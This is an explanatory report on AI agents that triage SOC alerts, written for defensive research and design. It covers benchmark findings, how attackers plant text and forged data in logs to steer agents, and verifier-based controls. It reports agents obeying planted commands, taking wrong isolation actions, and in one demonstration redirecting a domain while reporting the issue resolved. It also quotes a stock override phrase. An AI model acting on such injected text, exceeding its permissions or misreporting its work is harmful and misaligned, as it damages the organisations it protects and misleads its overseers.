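The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and cost the least. Chain-of-Verification missed the most, even though it processed more than six times as much text per alert. The methods usually had the evidence they needed, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were caught by at least one method.

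### When a search finds nothing

The agents often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. When ReAct's searches returned no records, it closed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across the five methods, 211 of the 602 missed attacks followed investigations that found no records.

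An empty result shows only that one search matched nothing. The agent may have searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour, or the attack may have left no other trace. Suppose a search would find a related record for 30% of attacks and 10% of harmless alerts. It would then come back empty for 70% of attacks and 90% of harmless alerts, so an empty result multiplies the odds of an attack by only 0.78. If the probability of an attack was 18% before the search, it is still about 15% afterwards.

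The habit is easy to overlook because it usually gives the right answer. Investigations without records led to the 211 wrong closures, but also to 937 correct ones, because most alerts were harmless.

These figures are correlations, and alerts that are harder to investigate may produce more empty searches. But on the 120 attack alerts for which both systems found records, the results were similar: Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct's weaker overall result therefore seems to come largely from ending up without records more often.

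### Why self-review made things worse

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both had the model check its own verdict, and both introduced more errors than they fixed. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification fixed 25 errors and introduced 132.

Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, which increased its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification mostly turned escalations into closures, which reduced the number of attacks it caught from 121 to 67. Self-review therefore has no consistent bias that a SOC could correct by moving a threshold.

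A likely reason is that the review added little information. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model retrieved no new record and only reinterpreted evidence it had already seen, with its earlier reasoning still in context. In the odds calculation, this amounts to running the same detector twice. When first verdicts are more often right than wrong, changing them without new evidence will tend to introduce more errors than it corrects.

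Telling a reviewer to look for faults helps in some cases. When Kaddour and colleagues asked models to find bugs instead of judging whether the work was correct, the share of failed tasks that received high confidence fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad work, so it was no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for bad work, though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

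Using different models does not guarantee independent judgments. In 87% of cases, three models agreed before any work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. A SOC that treated agreement between models as confirmation could be confident in a wrong diagnosis.

### How AIDA separates the roles

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, a system that divides an investigation among three language-model agents and an ordinary program. They share a ledger, a record to which entries can be added but never changed. An investigation works as follows:

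1. The Strategist, a language model, reads the alert and decides what to search for. After at most five searches it has to commit to a thesis, which states whether the alert is an attack or a false alarm, cites the supporting evidence and gives a confidence.
2. The Executor, the ordinary program, runs each search and enters the result in the ledger. It records a search that found nothing separately from one that failed to run.
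3. The Adversary, a second agent, sees the thesis and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the facts in the thesis appear in the ledger, then points out evidence that contradicts the thesis or names evidence that is missing. It can't run searches itself.
4. The Judge, a third agent, weighs the thesis and the challenge against the evidence. It either gives a verdict or requests another round of searches for something specific, up to a limit of three rounds.

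The Judge requires concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs either evidence that explains the activity as harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closure.

In one case, a user had logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist was 95% confident that this was an attack because the logins looked scripted. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and none from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge closed the alert, and the logins were in fact harmless.

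On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1%. It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other methods, and only 12 of the 230 were harmless. An investigation cost about 11 cents and took 12.7 seconds on average, so the check would add little delay even to a fast automatic response.

AIDA decides whether an analyst should look at an alert, not whether to isolate a machine. If a SOC used its verdicts for isolation, and 10 of 10,000 alerts were attacks, AIDA would flag about 10 attacks and 117 harmless alerts at the same error rates. Each flagged alert would then have about an 8% chance of being an attack. That is enough to justify isolating the laptop, but isolating the domain controller would require more evidence.

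### What produced the improvement

The debate between agents reduced false alarms, but it did not account for the drop in misses. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's theses, all of which called for escalating harmless alerts, and this cut false alarms from 43 to 12. The Judge never overturned a thesis that would have closed a real attack, so the Strategist alone would have had the same 3.1% miss rate. The Judge also never requested a second round.

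A smaller experiment on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attacks, removed one role at a time.

| Roles used | Attacks missed, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 | Tokens (units of text) per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary; the Adversary decides | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The only statistically clear result is that AIDA does worse without the Judge. The experiment does not show that the Adversary helps, although adding it more than doubles the amount of text processed.

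AIDA seems to catch more attacks mainly because it searches better and interprets empty results differently. Only 10 of its 225 attack investigations included an empty search, compared with 97 to 208 for the other methods. The Strategist's instructions tell it to try other search terms when it finds little. They also warn that a lack of related events does not make an alert harmless, and that the only sign of an attack may be in the alert itself, such as the name of a hacking tool in a web request. The designers adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario, which may have given AIDA an advantage over the general-purpose methods.

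The choice of alerts is a more serious limitation. The comparison with the other methods covers a single attack scenario, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules that detect errors on a web server. In the sample, those two rules never fired on harmless activity. A filter that escalated every alert from them and closed everything else would have missed only 5 attack alerts and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts. Nobody could have known this in advance, and such a filter would be useless on a network where ordinary visitors trigger the same errors. Because nearly all the attack alerts came from these two rules, the test provides little evidence about other kinds of attack. AIDA missed four of the five alerts from other stages of the attack, including one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights.

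AIDA also ran on a second scenario with more varied attacks, without the other methods for comparison. Among 337 alerts, it caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the attacker's sweep of the site, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same incomplete evidence and agreed to close the alert. Separate reviewers can catch faulty reasoning, but if they rely on one agent's searches, they also miss the evidence those searches miss.

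### Finding evidence is harder than judging it

Other benchmarks support the view that searching is the weak point. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave agents alerts and the recorded network traffic that caused them. GPT-5 classified 132 of 135 alerts correctly. The agents also investigated 25 full incidents, searching files, memory and traffic to answer a series of questions about each one. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered every question correctly in only 8 incidents. It averaged about 82% correct answers per incident, but an early mistake often led to errors in later answers that depended on it. In a real response, a missing answer could leave the team unaware of a second machine that the attacker controls.

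*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents find answers in 57 tables of security logs from eight simulated attacks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.606 out of 1, with partial credit for intermediate clues. GPT-4.1, the model used for the main ALERT-BENCH results, scored 0.338, so the five methods would probably miss fewer attacks with a newer model, though nobody has published that comparison.

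When models don't have to search for evidence, their typical error can be a false alarm rather than a missed attack. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave models the complete logs in blocks and asked whether each block showed an attack. On the larger of the two data sets, all five models flagged every attack, but Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 116 of 145 harmless blocks and GPT-5 flagged 12. Unusual names and large volumes of activity often set off the false alarms. With logs in the same condensed format, Llama 4 Maverick made no mistakes on the smaller data set but flagged 24 of the 145 harmless blocks in the larger one. A SOC can't assume that a model will be cautious about reporting an attack, or that an error rate measured on other data will hold for the SOC's own logs.

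A correct verdict can also rest on very little evidence. Begimher and colleagues counted how many facts an agent discovered beyond those in the alert, because an agent that only repeats the alert will often be right. For malicious files, the Amazon agent recognised 96.3% of attacks but found only 18.0% of the new facts that security engineers expected. The available logs recorded activity in the cloud account but not inside the machines. The agent's findings could justify an escalation but would provide little basis for deciding which machines to isolate.

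AI agents that can take containment actions often do so before they have investigated. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, gave four models tools to isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts during simulated attacks, and planted text in the evidence to mislead them. When the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of the simulations. GPT-5.2 acted earliest, at about the fourth of 15 steps, and had the highest rate of wrong actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and had the lowest rate, but it took no containment action in 37.5% of the simulations.

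Barnes also found that the four models retrieved trusted evidence about a target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. A SOC could enforce this step by having a program block any isolation unless the agent has already retrieved a trusted record about that machine. The check would be fast because the program would not have to assess whether the record supports the action, but it would therefore also allow isolations that the record does not support.

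### Closing an alert is also an action

Closing an alert ends the investigation, so if the alert was real, the attacker stays in place. This risk can be easy to overlook because closing an alert disrupts nobody. The check on an agent should therefore cover the alerts it closes as well as the machines it wants to isolate.

Accuracy is an especially poor guide when attacks are rare. With 10 attacks in 10,000 alerts, a system that closes every alert is right 99.9% of the time but misses every attack. AIDA's closures were 99.3% correct, but closing every alert in the same sample would have been 82% correct, so the 99.3% figure is meaningful only alongside the miss rate.

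The threshold formula also applies to closing alerts, where C is the loss from an unnecessary review by an analyst and D is the damage that a review would prevent. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use it in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, treating a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm. This gives a threshold of 1/11, so an agent should close an alert only if the probability of an attack is below 9.1%. With a default cut-off of 50%, the agent would close an alert that had a 40% chance of being real.

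A ratio of ten to one is probably too low for many SOCs. If an analyst needs 24 minutes, or 0.05 working days, to examine an alert, and missing an attack on a laptop means losing 50 working days, the threshold is about 0.1%. That equals the base rate in the example, so an agent that found no evidence either way could not close the alert. It would need some evidence that the alert is harmless.

Chowdhury and Tanvir add a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts even if they fall below the 9.1% threshold. But they define the most uncertain alerts as those with a probability between 45% and 55%, which is already far above the threshold, so the rule never changes a decision. To have any effect, the uncertain range would have to surround the threshold.

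Closing an alert is riskier than escalating it, but the five methods in ALERT-BENCH ran about as many searches before closing as before escalating. Four of the five had found fewer records when they closed an alert than when they escalated one. AIDA, by contrast, averaged 4.8 searches before closing and 2.3 before escalating.

An agent also needs a verdict for cases it can't settle. The workflow in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) allows four verdicts: malicious, benign, uncertain, and in need of further investigation. The last triggers another set of searches, limited to one repeat to keep the experiment simple. A SOC could send uncertain alerts to an analyst instead of forcing the agent to guess.

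A SOC learns that it wrongly isolated a machine when the user complains, but it may not learn that an alert was wrongly closed until the attacker does damage. Rechecking a random sample of closed alerts would reveal little when few of them are real attacks. If an agent closed about 9,900 alerts and three were real attacks, an analyst who rechecked 300 would have about a 9% chance of finding even one. Staging harmless imitation attacks and counting how many the agent closes would measure the miss rate faster, provided the imitations resemble the attacks the SOC faces.

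## Evidence that an attacker can write or forge

An agent can reason correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the attacker supplied its evidence. Attackers write part of the data a SOC collects just by using the systems it monitors. A web server's log includes the URL a visitor requested and the name of the visitor's browser, and the visitor can set both to any text. Attackers can also choose the text of email subjects, file names, attempted usernames and the domain names a computer looks up.

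Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that the SOC delivers attacker-written text to its own AI. Someone who plants text on a web page must wait for a victim to visit, but a SOC logs suspicious requests on purpose. Decoys, fake resources meant to attract intruders, add to the exposure. According to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), an attacker who can write to a decoy can put any text there and expect a defender to read it.

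### Three ways to mislead a response agent

An attacker can plant text that the agent takes as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. An attacker can also plant false data that contains no instruction, so that the agent carries out its proper task on wrong facts. False data can make a healthy machine look compromised, so that the SOC disconnects its own systems, or make a real attack look routine, so that the agent closes the alert.

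An attacker can also mislead responders without falsifying any data. In the earlier example of the laptop and the domain controller, an intruder on the laptop could try to get the domain controller isolated by asking it to look up a suspicious name, and every log entry about the request would be genuine.

The chance of forgery limits how much a piece of evidence can prove. Suppose, with invented figures, that a record appears for 99% of compromised machines and 1% of healthy ones, so finding it multiplies the odds of compromise by 99. If the domain controller's probability of compromise was 1% before the record was found, it is now 50%, above the 20% threshold for isolation. Now suppose also a 10% chance that an intruder elsewhere has planted the record to make a healthy domain controller look compromised. The record would then appear for about 11% of healthy machines and multiply the odds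 by only 9. The probability of compromise would be about 8%, too low to justify isolation.

### Forged addresses and automatic blocking

Attackers could use automatic defences against their owners long before language models existed. Some firewalls block any address that appears to send an attack. But the sender of an internet packet fills in the source address, and some protocols never confirm it. An attacker could therefore send an easily detected attack under the address of a business partner or the defender's own name server, and the firewall would block that partner or server. Forgery is harder with protocols such as TCP, where the sender has to receive a reply at the stated address before sending data.

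The program fail2ban reads login logs and blocks addresses with repeated failures. In 2006 and 2007, security researchers reported that an attacker could make fail2ban block another computer by putting that computer's address into text that the login service recorded. Even if they don't detect the forgery, administrators can reduce the damage by listing addresses that fail2ban should never block and by setting blocks to expire.

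Response agents can also act on text that an attacker has planted. Barnes tested this in simulated incidents, counting a violation whenever an agent's command contained a detail, such as a machine name, that appeared only in the planted text. Planted text that gave crude orders caused violations in 0% to 7% of cases, depending on the model, while text written to fit the incident caused them in 15% to 25%.

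### The telemetry manipulation study

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether an outsider could steer the agents that diagnose faults in online services. These agents read telemetry (logs, performance measurements and request traces) and propose or apply a fix. The attacker had no special access to the system and no inside knowledge of it.

The attacker first runs a program that sends the service many malformed requests, with the attacker's text in every field the program can alter. Applications tend to log failed requests together with the input that caused them, so some of the text ends up in the telemetry. The burst of errors also sets off an alert, which starts the agent. The agent reads the planted text, which contains a plausible explanation for the errors and a "fix" that would weaken the system. Strict format checks do not stop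 this attack because it leaves the log's format intact, whereas older log-forging attacks often relied on breaking it.

Pasquini and colleagues attacked three demonstration applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service. They tested each with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful fixes. The fixes were adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a vulnerable version, and weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent adopted the attacker's fix in 90% of the 180 trials. The success rate was lowest for the hotel service, at 82%, because the planted text could reach its telemetry only inside web addresses, where encoding garbled the text.

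The 90% figure covers fixes that the agents proposed, so a reviewer or a policy verifier might have stopped some of them. However, the agents often made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding correct details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software.

The attack's success depended on the wording of the planted text. In the most vulnerable configuration, the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ten familiar prompt injections, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions. None worked, and the agent recognised more than half of the attempts as malicious. Two commercial detectors, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, flagged none of the false diagnoses, while DataSentinel, a research detector, caught 15%.

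The study dealt with IT faults, not security incidents. Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to work on SOC agents too, but they did not test that.

### Later tests

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted harmful commands in cloud logs, many of them disguised as repair instructions, and gave eight models tools to investigate and fix problems. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. But Sonnet issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of these trials and in none of 50 trials on harmless logs, so the planted text probably still influenced it. In one case Gemini identified a command as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to the attacker, but issued the rest, which would have changed a live setting.

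Tests on security logs show that text planted in a log entry can hide an attack from the model reading it. Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, 120 malicious log entries in each test. When an entry falsely claimed that a SOC administrator had approved it, the model labelled 68% of the attacks harmless. Summaries were more vulnerable. Text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a harmless verdict succeeded in 96% of cases. The summaries usually left out the attack or played it down without calling it harmless, so a monitor that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed them.

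Attackers can also split planted text across several log entries to evade filters that examine one entry at a time. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this succeeded in 76.4% of attempts. The attackers' goals included causing false alarms as well as concealing activity. Combining filtering, stricter prompts and output checks cut successful attacks by about 90%, but 8.4% of attempts still succeeded.

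A blocked request can still be dangerous if the log keeps its text and an AI agent reads it. SecurityWeek's *'Ghostjacking' Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a demonstration by Tenet, a company that sells protection against rogue agents. Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and logged it word for word. When an analyst asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review the event, the agent redirected the organisation's web domain to the attacker and reported the issue as resolved. Tenet says this worked in 9 of 10 attempts.

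### False data disguised as trusted data

Most of the attacks so far work by telling an agent what to do or conclude. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead tested planted data that imitates a trusted part of a record. For example, an email's body can contain text laid out like a second email from a trusted colleague. Ordinary software treats it all as one message, but a language model may read it as two. The imitation doesn't have to match the real format exactly.

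In a test of office tasks such as email and banking, planted instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time against an agent using GPT-5.2, while these data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time. The researchers then added defences one at a time.

| Defence | How it works | Data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Input filter | Looks for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| Output check | A second model compares each action with the user's request | 45.4% |
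| Fixed plan | The agent plans its steps before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random labels | Genuine field names carry a code the attacker can't predict | 28.7% |
| Two models | The model that chooses actions never reads untrusted text | 25.0% |
| Action policy | Rules limit which tools and values the agent may use | 22.2% |
| Strict source tracking | Rules block unsafe uses of untrusted data, including indirect ones | 0% |

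Choi and colleagues also made coding agents accept a forged record of a code review that never took place. In a SOC, an attacker might similarly forge a record showing that a malware scan had already found nothing. So if an agent is required to consult trusted evidence before isolating a machine, a separate program needs to confirm that it did.

### Cleaning untrusted fields

Pasquini and colleagues proposed a filter called AIOpsShield. Before deployment, the defender sends the application requests that contain a unique marker word, then searches the telemetry for the marker to find where an outsider can write. The filter builds a template for each such entry and later replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent reads it. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect, for example, that one username caused 50 failures. Analysts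 keep access to the original text.

None of the attacks worked with the filter in place. The filter barely affected normal performance. On 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the filter and 18 without it. An attacker's text can still reach the agent if no template covers it or if it arrives by another route, such as a malicious tool.

The filter relies on the fact that text from users rarely helps explain an IT fault. In security work, that text may be the main evidence. A hacking tool's name in a web request can be the only sign of an attack, and the filter would replace it with a label. A SOC could run fixed detection rules on the original text and pass only the results to the agent, but the agent would then miss any attack the rules did not detect.

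A lighter filter keeps more evidence but stops fewer attacks. When Pandey and Bhujang marked fields as untrusted and removed suspicious phrases, the most successful attack on summaries, a false claim of authority, still worked in 35% of cases. Cleaning text also does not remove false signals that come from behaviour, such as an intruder's deliberate lookup through the domain controller.

### Keeping data apart from instructions

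A simple way to separate data from instructions is to put each log field inside labelled tags and tell the model that the contents are data. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, this reduced the success rate of false approvals from 68% to 15%, but the success rate of the most effective attack on summaries fell only from 96% to 75%.

Filters that look for instructions can miss a command planted in a log because the surrounding text makes it look plausible. Of Shah's 32 malicious entries, Microsoft's filter caught one and Google's caught none, although both detected the same commands without the log text. Telling agents to report problems but not fix them worked better. With that instruction, seven of the eight models issued the planted command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama did so in 30%.

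Separation is stronger when one model reads untrusted text and extracts values, and a second model chooses actions without seeing the text. The first model can still extract a false value, which is why a quarter of Choi and colleagues' data attacks succeeded. Even perfect separation would leave this problem, because a model that never follows instructions in a log entry may still treat the entry's false data as accurate.

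### Recording where each fact came from

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in four other countries, recommends that AI agents consider how trustworthy their data sources are and show where the key parts of an answer came from. It describes input controls as only a partial remedy.

Software can record where each piece of evidence came from by attaching a source tag to it. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes a design in which anything derived from several items inherits all their tags. A summary of ten internal records and one web request would therefore also carry the web visitor's tag. The software that collects the data should write the tags, since an agent that has misread its evidence may also misreport the source. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) has agents report their sources but does not fully trust those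 reports on their own.

Strict tracking stopped every data attack in Choi and colleagues' test, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. The drop could be larger in a SOC, where most investigations involve text that an attacker could have written. A tag also identifies only a record's source. The firewall's record of the domain controller's connection would be tagged as fully trusted but could still mislead the agent.

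### Requiring a second independent source

An agent can detect false data that contains no instructions by comparing it with a second source. In one *ClawSafety* (2026) test, attackers slightly altered the values on a web dashboard. The attack failed against every model because the agents compared the dashboard with local files and relied on the files.

The sources have to be independent, meaning that an attacker who can write to one cannot write to the other. Two alerts based on the same log count as one source. For the domain controller, the agent could compare the firewall's record with the EDR software's record and the lookup log. The EDR record would show that the name-lookup service made the connection, and the lookup log would show that the laptop requested the lookup. Together these records would explain the domain controller's behaviour and point to the laptop.

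An intruder with administrator rights may be able to alter a machine's logs and disable its EDR software, so two sources on one machine can fail together. If containment requires two sources, the attacker can also prevent it by disabling one of them. A SOC could therefore require a second source before isolating a domain controller but not before isolating a laptop.

Closing an alert calls for similar care. Pandey and Bhujang recommend allowing a model to advise taking no action only if it cites explicit evidence that a program can check.

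### Limiting what an action may depend on

A program can restrict which sources determine an action instead of judging every fact. *ROPE* (2026) sets two conditions for trusting a value: an attacker can't forge its origin, and the user has authorised that origin. The second condition is needed because a stranger's email can carry a valid signature. A platform's own log of the user's completed transactions meets both conditions.

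A SOC could apply the same idea by accepting isolation targets only from its asset inventory and software only from an approved list. These rules would block a machine name that an attacker invented and the malicious software source in Pasquini and colleagues' study.

Such rules don't stop an attacker who steers the agent towards a legitimate target. The domain controller is in the inventory, so a proposal to isolate it would pass. A stricter rule could also require the reasons for isolation to come from trusted sources, but it would delay or prevent the response to a real attack whose only evidence was text the attacker wrote.

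## Checking a proposed action against policy and asset records

An agent that is allowed to isolate any machine in the asset inventory could isolate the domain controller. Preventing that requires a program, called a policy verifier, that looks up how important the machine is and applies a rule about machines of that kind. The verifier checks only whether the rules permit the action, not whether the diagnosis is right.

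### The model proposes and a program decides

In this design, the response agent cannot send commands directly to the tools that make changes. It writes a request in a fixed format, for example to isolate a certain machine. The verifier reads the request, looks up facts such as the machine's importance and any approvals on record, and applies its rules. If the rules allow the action, the command goes to the EDR software or the firewall. Otherwise the agent receives a refusal, usually with a reason, and can propose something else.

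The verifier is an ordinary program, so it always returns the same decision for the same request and records, and engineers can test its rules before an incident. Text planted in a log can't change those rules, even if it changes what the agent proposes.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write their rules in Datalog, a language originally made for querying databases. One rule reads:

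`Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a).`

The policy check denies any unapproved action that calls a protected interface, and a denial always overrides a permission. For a similar system, *Tether* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that adding permissive rules can never cancel a denial. This is useful where several teams write rules over many years, because a new rule that lets the agent isolate servers at night can't accidentally undo an old one that protects the payment server.

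Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a denied action never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through the verifier and the facts the verifier uses are true. The PocketOS deletion would have failed the first condition, because the agent sent its command directly to the hosting company instead of through its usual tools. A SOC therefore has to keep the credentials for its security tools where only the verifier can use them.

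The check adds very little delay. With 32 agents running at once, Palumbo and colleagues measured a median of under a millisecond per decision.

### SOCpilot's rules and repairs

*SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to whole response plans. A language model reads an incident record and drafts a plan for an analyst to review, using only actions from a catalogue of five. The model does not run any of the actions itself.

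| Action | Needs approval | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Collect forensic evidence | No | Must come before restoring a machine |
| Isolate a machine | Yes | Mandatory if the logs show a reverse shell |
| Reset administrator credentials | No | None |
| Block an outgoing address | No | None |
| Restore a machine | Yes | Only after collecting evidence |

A reverse shell is a connection from a compromised machine that lets an attacker type commands on it remotely. The rules belong to three families: mandatory actions, required order and required approval. The verifier repairs a plan that breaks them, in three passes:

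1. It adds any mandatory action that is missing.
2. It adds any missing prerequisite ahead of the action that needs it, and repeats this until the plan satisfies every order rule.
3. It removes any action that needs approval and has none. In an alternative setting, it keeps the action and refers it to a person.

Barbieri and colleagues give the example of a plan whose only step is to restore a machine. The second pass inserts evidence collection before the restoration and records an order violation. The third pass finds no approval, removes the restoration and records a second violation. The analyst receives a plan that only collects evidence. That plan destroys no evidence, but it leaves the machine out of service until somebody asks for approval to restore it.

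In another case, the order of the passes could undo a mandatory action. If the logs show a reverse shell, the first pass adds an isolation. Isolation also needs approval, so the third pass would apparently remove it, and the attacker would keep the connection that the mandatory rule was meant to cut. Referring the isolation to a person would avoid this. The experiment did not test this conflict because none of the incidents in the study contained the required pattern.

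### The 466 removed actions

The study used 200 real, closed incidents from a financial institution's SOC. It produced 800 plans, because two models each wrote two plans per incident, one from a prompt without the policy and one from a prompt that listed the rules.

| Model | Plans that broke a rule, without policy text | With policy text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

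The same policy text made one model's plans much worse and the other's slightly better. The verifier then changed 56% of the plans, removing 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations), and the violation rates fell to about zero.

That fall was certain whatever the models proposed, because only the approval rules ever fired, not the mandatory or order rules, and the verifier removes every action that lacks a required approval. In a separate check with 14 actions and 18 rules, Barbieri and colleagues confirmed that the software can carry out the other repairs.

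The violation rates before verification are also less alarming than they look. A plan is a list of action names, so a model could not make a restoration conditional on approval. Because no incident record contained an approval for a restoration, every proposal to restore a machine counted as a violation. With the policy in its prompt, Claude proposed restoration in 86.5% of its plans, up from 32.5% without it, and these proposals account for nearly all of its 87% violation rate. Barbieri and colleagues do not identify the cause of the increase, but the policy text names restoration and may have suggested it to the model. An analyst who reviews every plan anyway might not object to a proposed restoration.

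For comparison, the study found no rule violations by the analysts who originally handled the 200 cases. The researchers had no approval logs, so they used keywords to match each task in the analysts' records to an action in the catalogue, and inferred the approvals from that mapping. If an analyst had isolated a machine without permission, the study would have counted the isolation as approved.

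The same inference explains why the verifier never removed a step that the analysts had taken. Their isolations counted as approved and none of their tasks matched restoration, so the verifier could remove only actions missing from their records. The counts are consistent with this explanation. The records contain 191 isolations for 200 incidents, which leaves nine incidents without one if each had at most one, and the verifier removed eight or nine isolations from each set of 200 plans. After the removals, the share of proposed actions that analysts had also taken rose from 67–83% to 93–98%, again because of how the researchers defined approval.

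The study's most useful finding is that the models differed, so a SOC can't assume that adding its policy to a prompt will make a model follow it more closely. The alternative setting, which keeps the 466 actions for a person to decide on, is probably closer to what a SOC would want, but an analyst would then get an approval request in more than half of the plans.

### Policy text compared with enforcement

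Tests outside security compare prompts and enforcement more clearly. Palumbo and colleagues had three models act as customer service agents for an airline and an online shop. Every prompt included the company's policy, and in half of the trials a verifier also enforced it. Enforcement raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. The effect varied by model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81%.

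Blocking an agent's actions can help it finish the task. Many tools accept any well-formed command, even if it violates policy. In the airline tests reported in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), 78% of the failures by GPT-4o-mini, an older model, put the database into a forbidden state without producing an error message. Four short rules raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42%, because the agent learned from a refusal that something was wrong while it could still change course. Security tools can behave in the same way. For example, a firewall that accepts a block on the organisation's own name server will report success.

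Agents do not always recover from a refusal. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested two small open models on similar tasks with a checking step that intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions. In most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and within the rules. At best, they succeeded after only 21% of interventions. However, the checker was the same language model as the agent, and after three refusals in a row the system allowed the last proposed action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, notes that the finding rests on this one study.

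The current models that Palumbo and colleagues tested recovered much better. On airline tasks where the verifier blocked at least one action, the success rate was 31 percentage points higher than on the same tasks without enforcement. In another of their tests, agents had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a database of drug labels. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without enforcement. Enforcement reduced this to zero, because each refusal message identified the missing approval and the agents obtained it before trying again. The answers were correct in all 15 trials both with and without enforcement, which added about eight seconds per trial.

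An attacker keeps working while an agent looks for a permitted plan, so a SOC should limit how many times the agent can retry after a refusal and pass the case to an analyst once it reaches that limit. Accepting the last proposal instead, as Sah and colleagues' system did, would defeat the purpose of the check.

### The records that Agent-Lock consults

SOCpilot would treat the laptop and the domain controller the same way, because its rules depend on the incident and the type of action, and its field for a machine's importance just copies the incident's severity. Agent-Lock, the verifier that Addington describes, instead checks each action against records about the organisation.

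The agent submits a structured request for each action. The request states the action, target, justification, risk level and rollback plan, and lists the evidence with a source, reference and confidence for each item. A program rejects any request that does not fit the format. The verifier then consults seven records.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Assets | Each machine's owner and importance, from Tier 0 to Tier 3 |
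| Identities | Each account's role, such as administrator or service account |
| Time | Business hours, maintenance windows, and periods when nobody may make changes |
| Changes | Approved change tickets, with the approvers, the machines and the permitted actions |
| Budgets | How many disruptive actions an agent may take against a machine or account in a given period |
| Connections | The links that monitoring and logins depend on |
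| Source trust | A score for each kind of evidence, based on how it turned out in past incidents |

The time and change records help with cases an agent can easily misread. In one of Addington's examples, an agent detects high processor use during planned maintenance and stops the process responsible, which turns out to be a backup. A verifier that checks the maintenance schedule could catch the mistake without any information about the diagnosis.

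Budgets limit the damage from many small actions. Agent-Lock also refers a request to a person if the agent has taken more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. This limit catches sudden bursts, but an agent could take one such action every 30 seconds, or 120 in an hour, without exceeding it. A SOC would need a second limit over a longer period to catch this.

The reachability rule covers the combined effect of several actions. The verifier predicts which connections would remain after an action and blocks it if the SOC would lose contact with a core system, such as the login service, the log collectors or the EDR management server. If a branch office sends its logs over two links, cutting either one alone is harmless, so a check on single actions would allow both cuts. The reachability rule would allow the first cut and block the second.

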